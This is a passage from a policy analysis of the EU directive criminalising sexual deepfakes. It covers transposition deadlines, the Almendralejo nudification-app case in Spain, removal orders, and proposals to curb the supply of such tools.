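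The other condition is serious harm. According to the preamble, a court can infer from the circumstances that harm was likely, so the member should not have to prove that she fell ill. Rigotti and her co-authors fear that victims will have to testify about their suffering anyway. A defence lawyer might also suggest that a politician is used to attacks. Prosecutors would have a good answer under the directive, because national courts may be able to count the offender's targeting of her as a public representative as an aggravating factor.

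Member states may go further than the directive, and Rigotti and her co-authors want them to criminalise making such images as well as sharing them. They argue that the violation of a woman's sexual autonomy begins when the image is made. Images kept private can also leak years later. But police would have to look for evidence on private devices, and many suspects would be teenagers. A country could limit such searches by investigating only after a specific complaint, for instance from a woman who has seen the images on a colleague's laptop. The case of the television presenter Collien Fernandes has started a debate in Germany about changing the criminal law, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized violence in the digital sphere*.

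Member states have until 14 June 2027 to put the directive into national law, according to Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world*. That is more than six months after the ban starts, so in the meantime a victim may live in a country that has not yet introduced even the minimum offence. Denmark is not bound by the directive. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Conclusions on Preventing and combating cyber violence against girls* (2026) called for "timely and compliant" national laws, which suggests that ministers did not take them for granted. Under the directive, the maximum sentence for the offence must be at least one year in prison.

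### What happened in Almendralejo

In 2023, boys in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, used a nudification app on photos of girls they knew and shared the results in WhatsApp groups. More than 20 girls were affected, some as young as 11. In 2024, a youth court in Badajoz sentenced 15 minors to a year's probation for creating child abuse images and for offences against the girls' moral integrity. They also had to attend classes on equality and the responsible use of technology.

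Spain's data protection agency dealt with the case separately. In 2025 it fined one person 2,000 euros for spreading the pictures, then reduced the fine to 1,200 euros because the person accepted responsibility and paid early.

The girls' age made the criminal case easier because EU law on child sexual abuse requires countries to punish producing such material, not just publishing it. Both that law and the newer directive can apply to a fake of a minor, and *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* (Rigotti, Pasvanti Gkioka and colleagues, 2025) examines how they fit together. If the same boys had made fake nudes of an adult teacher and kept them on their phones, the directive would not have covered it.

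The case also supports the ban. The youth court and the data protection agency both dealt with people who had made or shared the pictures, and neither pursued the company that supplied the app. Punishing 15 teenagers does not stop other students from using it. Under the new ban, the company would be breaking EU law by offering the app, regardless of how the boys used it.

### Removal and prevention

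Shultz and his colleagues want search engines to remove all results from a website automatically once the authorities have seized it. This is their easiest proposal to support. It is unlikely to hide lawful pages, because an authority has already decided that the site should be taken down, and Google would need one instruction instead of a request from every victim. Lawmakers would still need an exception for seizures that a court later overturns.

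They also want regulators to act without waiting for complaints, and they want stronger rules for collective claims, so that the 22 members on gateway sites could bring one case together if the same operator ran their pages. This would matter even more for women without a parliamentary office, because few of them can pay a lawyer to pursue an anonymous website. Their other main proposal, duties for app stores, hosts and payment companies, would affect the supply of tools more than the pictures already online.

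Article 23 of the directive could also help, because it requires countries to let authorities order hosting companies to remove illegal intimate images or block access to them. But Rigotti and her co-authors point out that an order lapses if the criminal case ends without a conviction, and they doubt that a victim can get one without reporting a crime. She could lose her best means of getting a picture removed only because the police never identified the uploader. Countries could avoid this by also allowing civil courts or a regulator to issue orders.

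Supporters can fairly reply that the ban was never meant to do all this. McNamara aimed to stop new images at source, and the other laws still apply alongside the ban. Shultz, one of the critics, makes much the same case for prevention, writing that a fake can spread faster than anyone can chase it down.

The reply defends the ban convincingly, but not the EU's laws as a whole, because the laws meant to deal with existing pictures have no deadline and let some makers go unpunished. The ban comes too late for the eight members already shown in fakes online. It could still help the 22 on gateway sites if regulators shut down the linked tools before someone clicks through to them.
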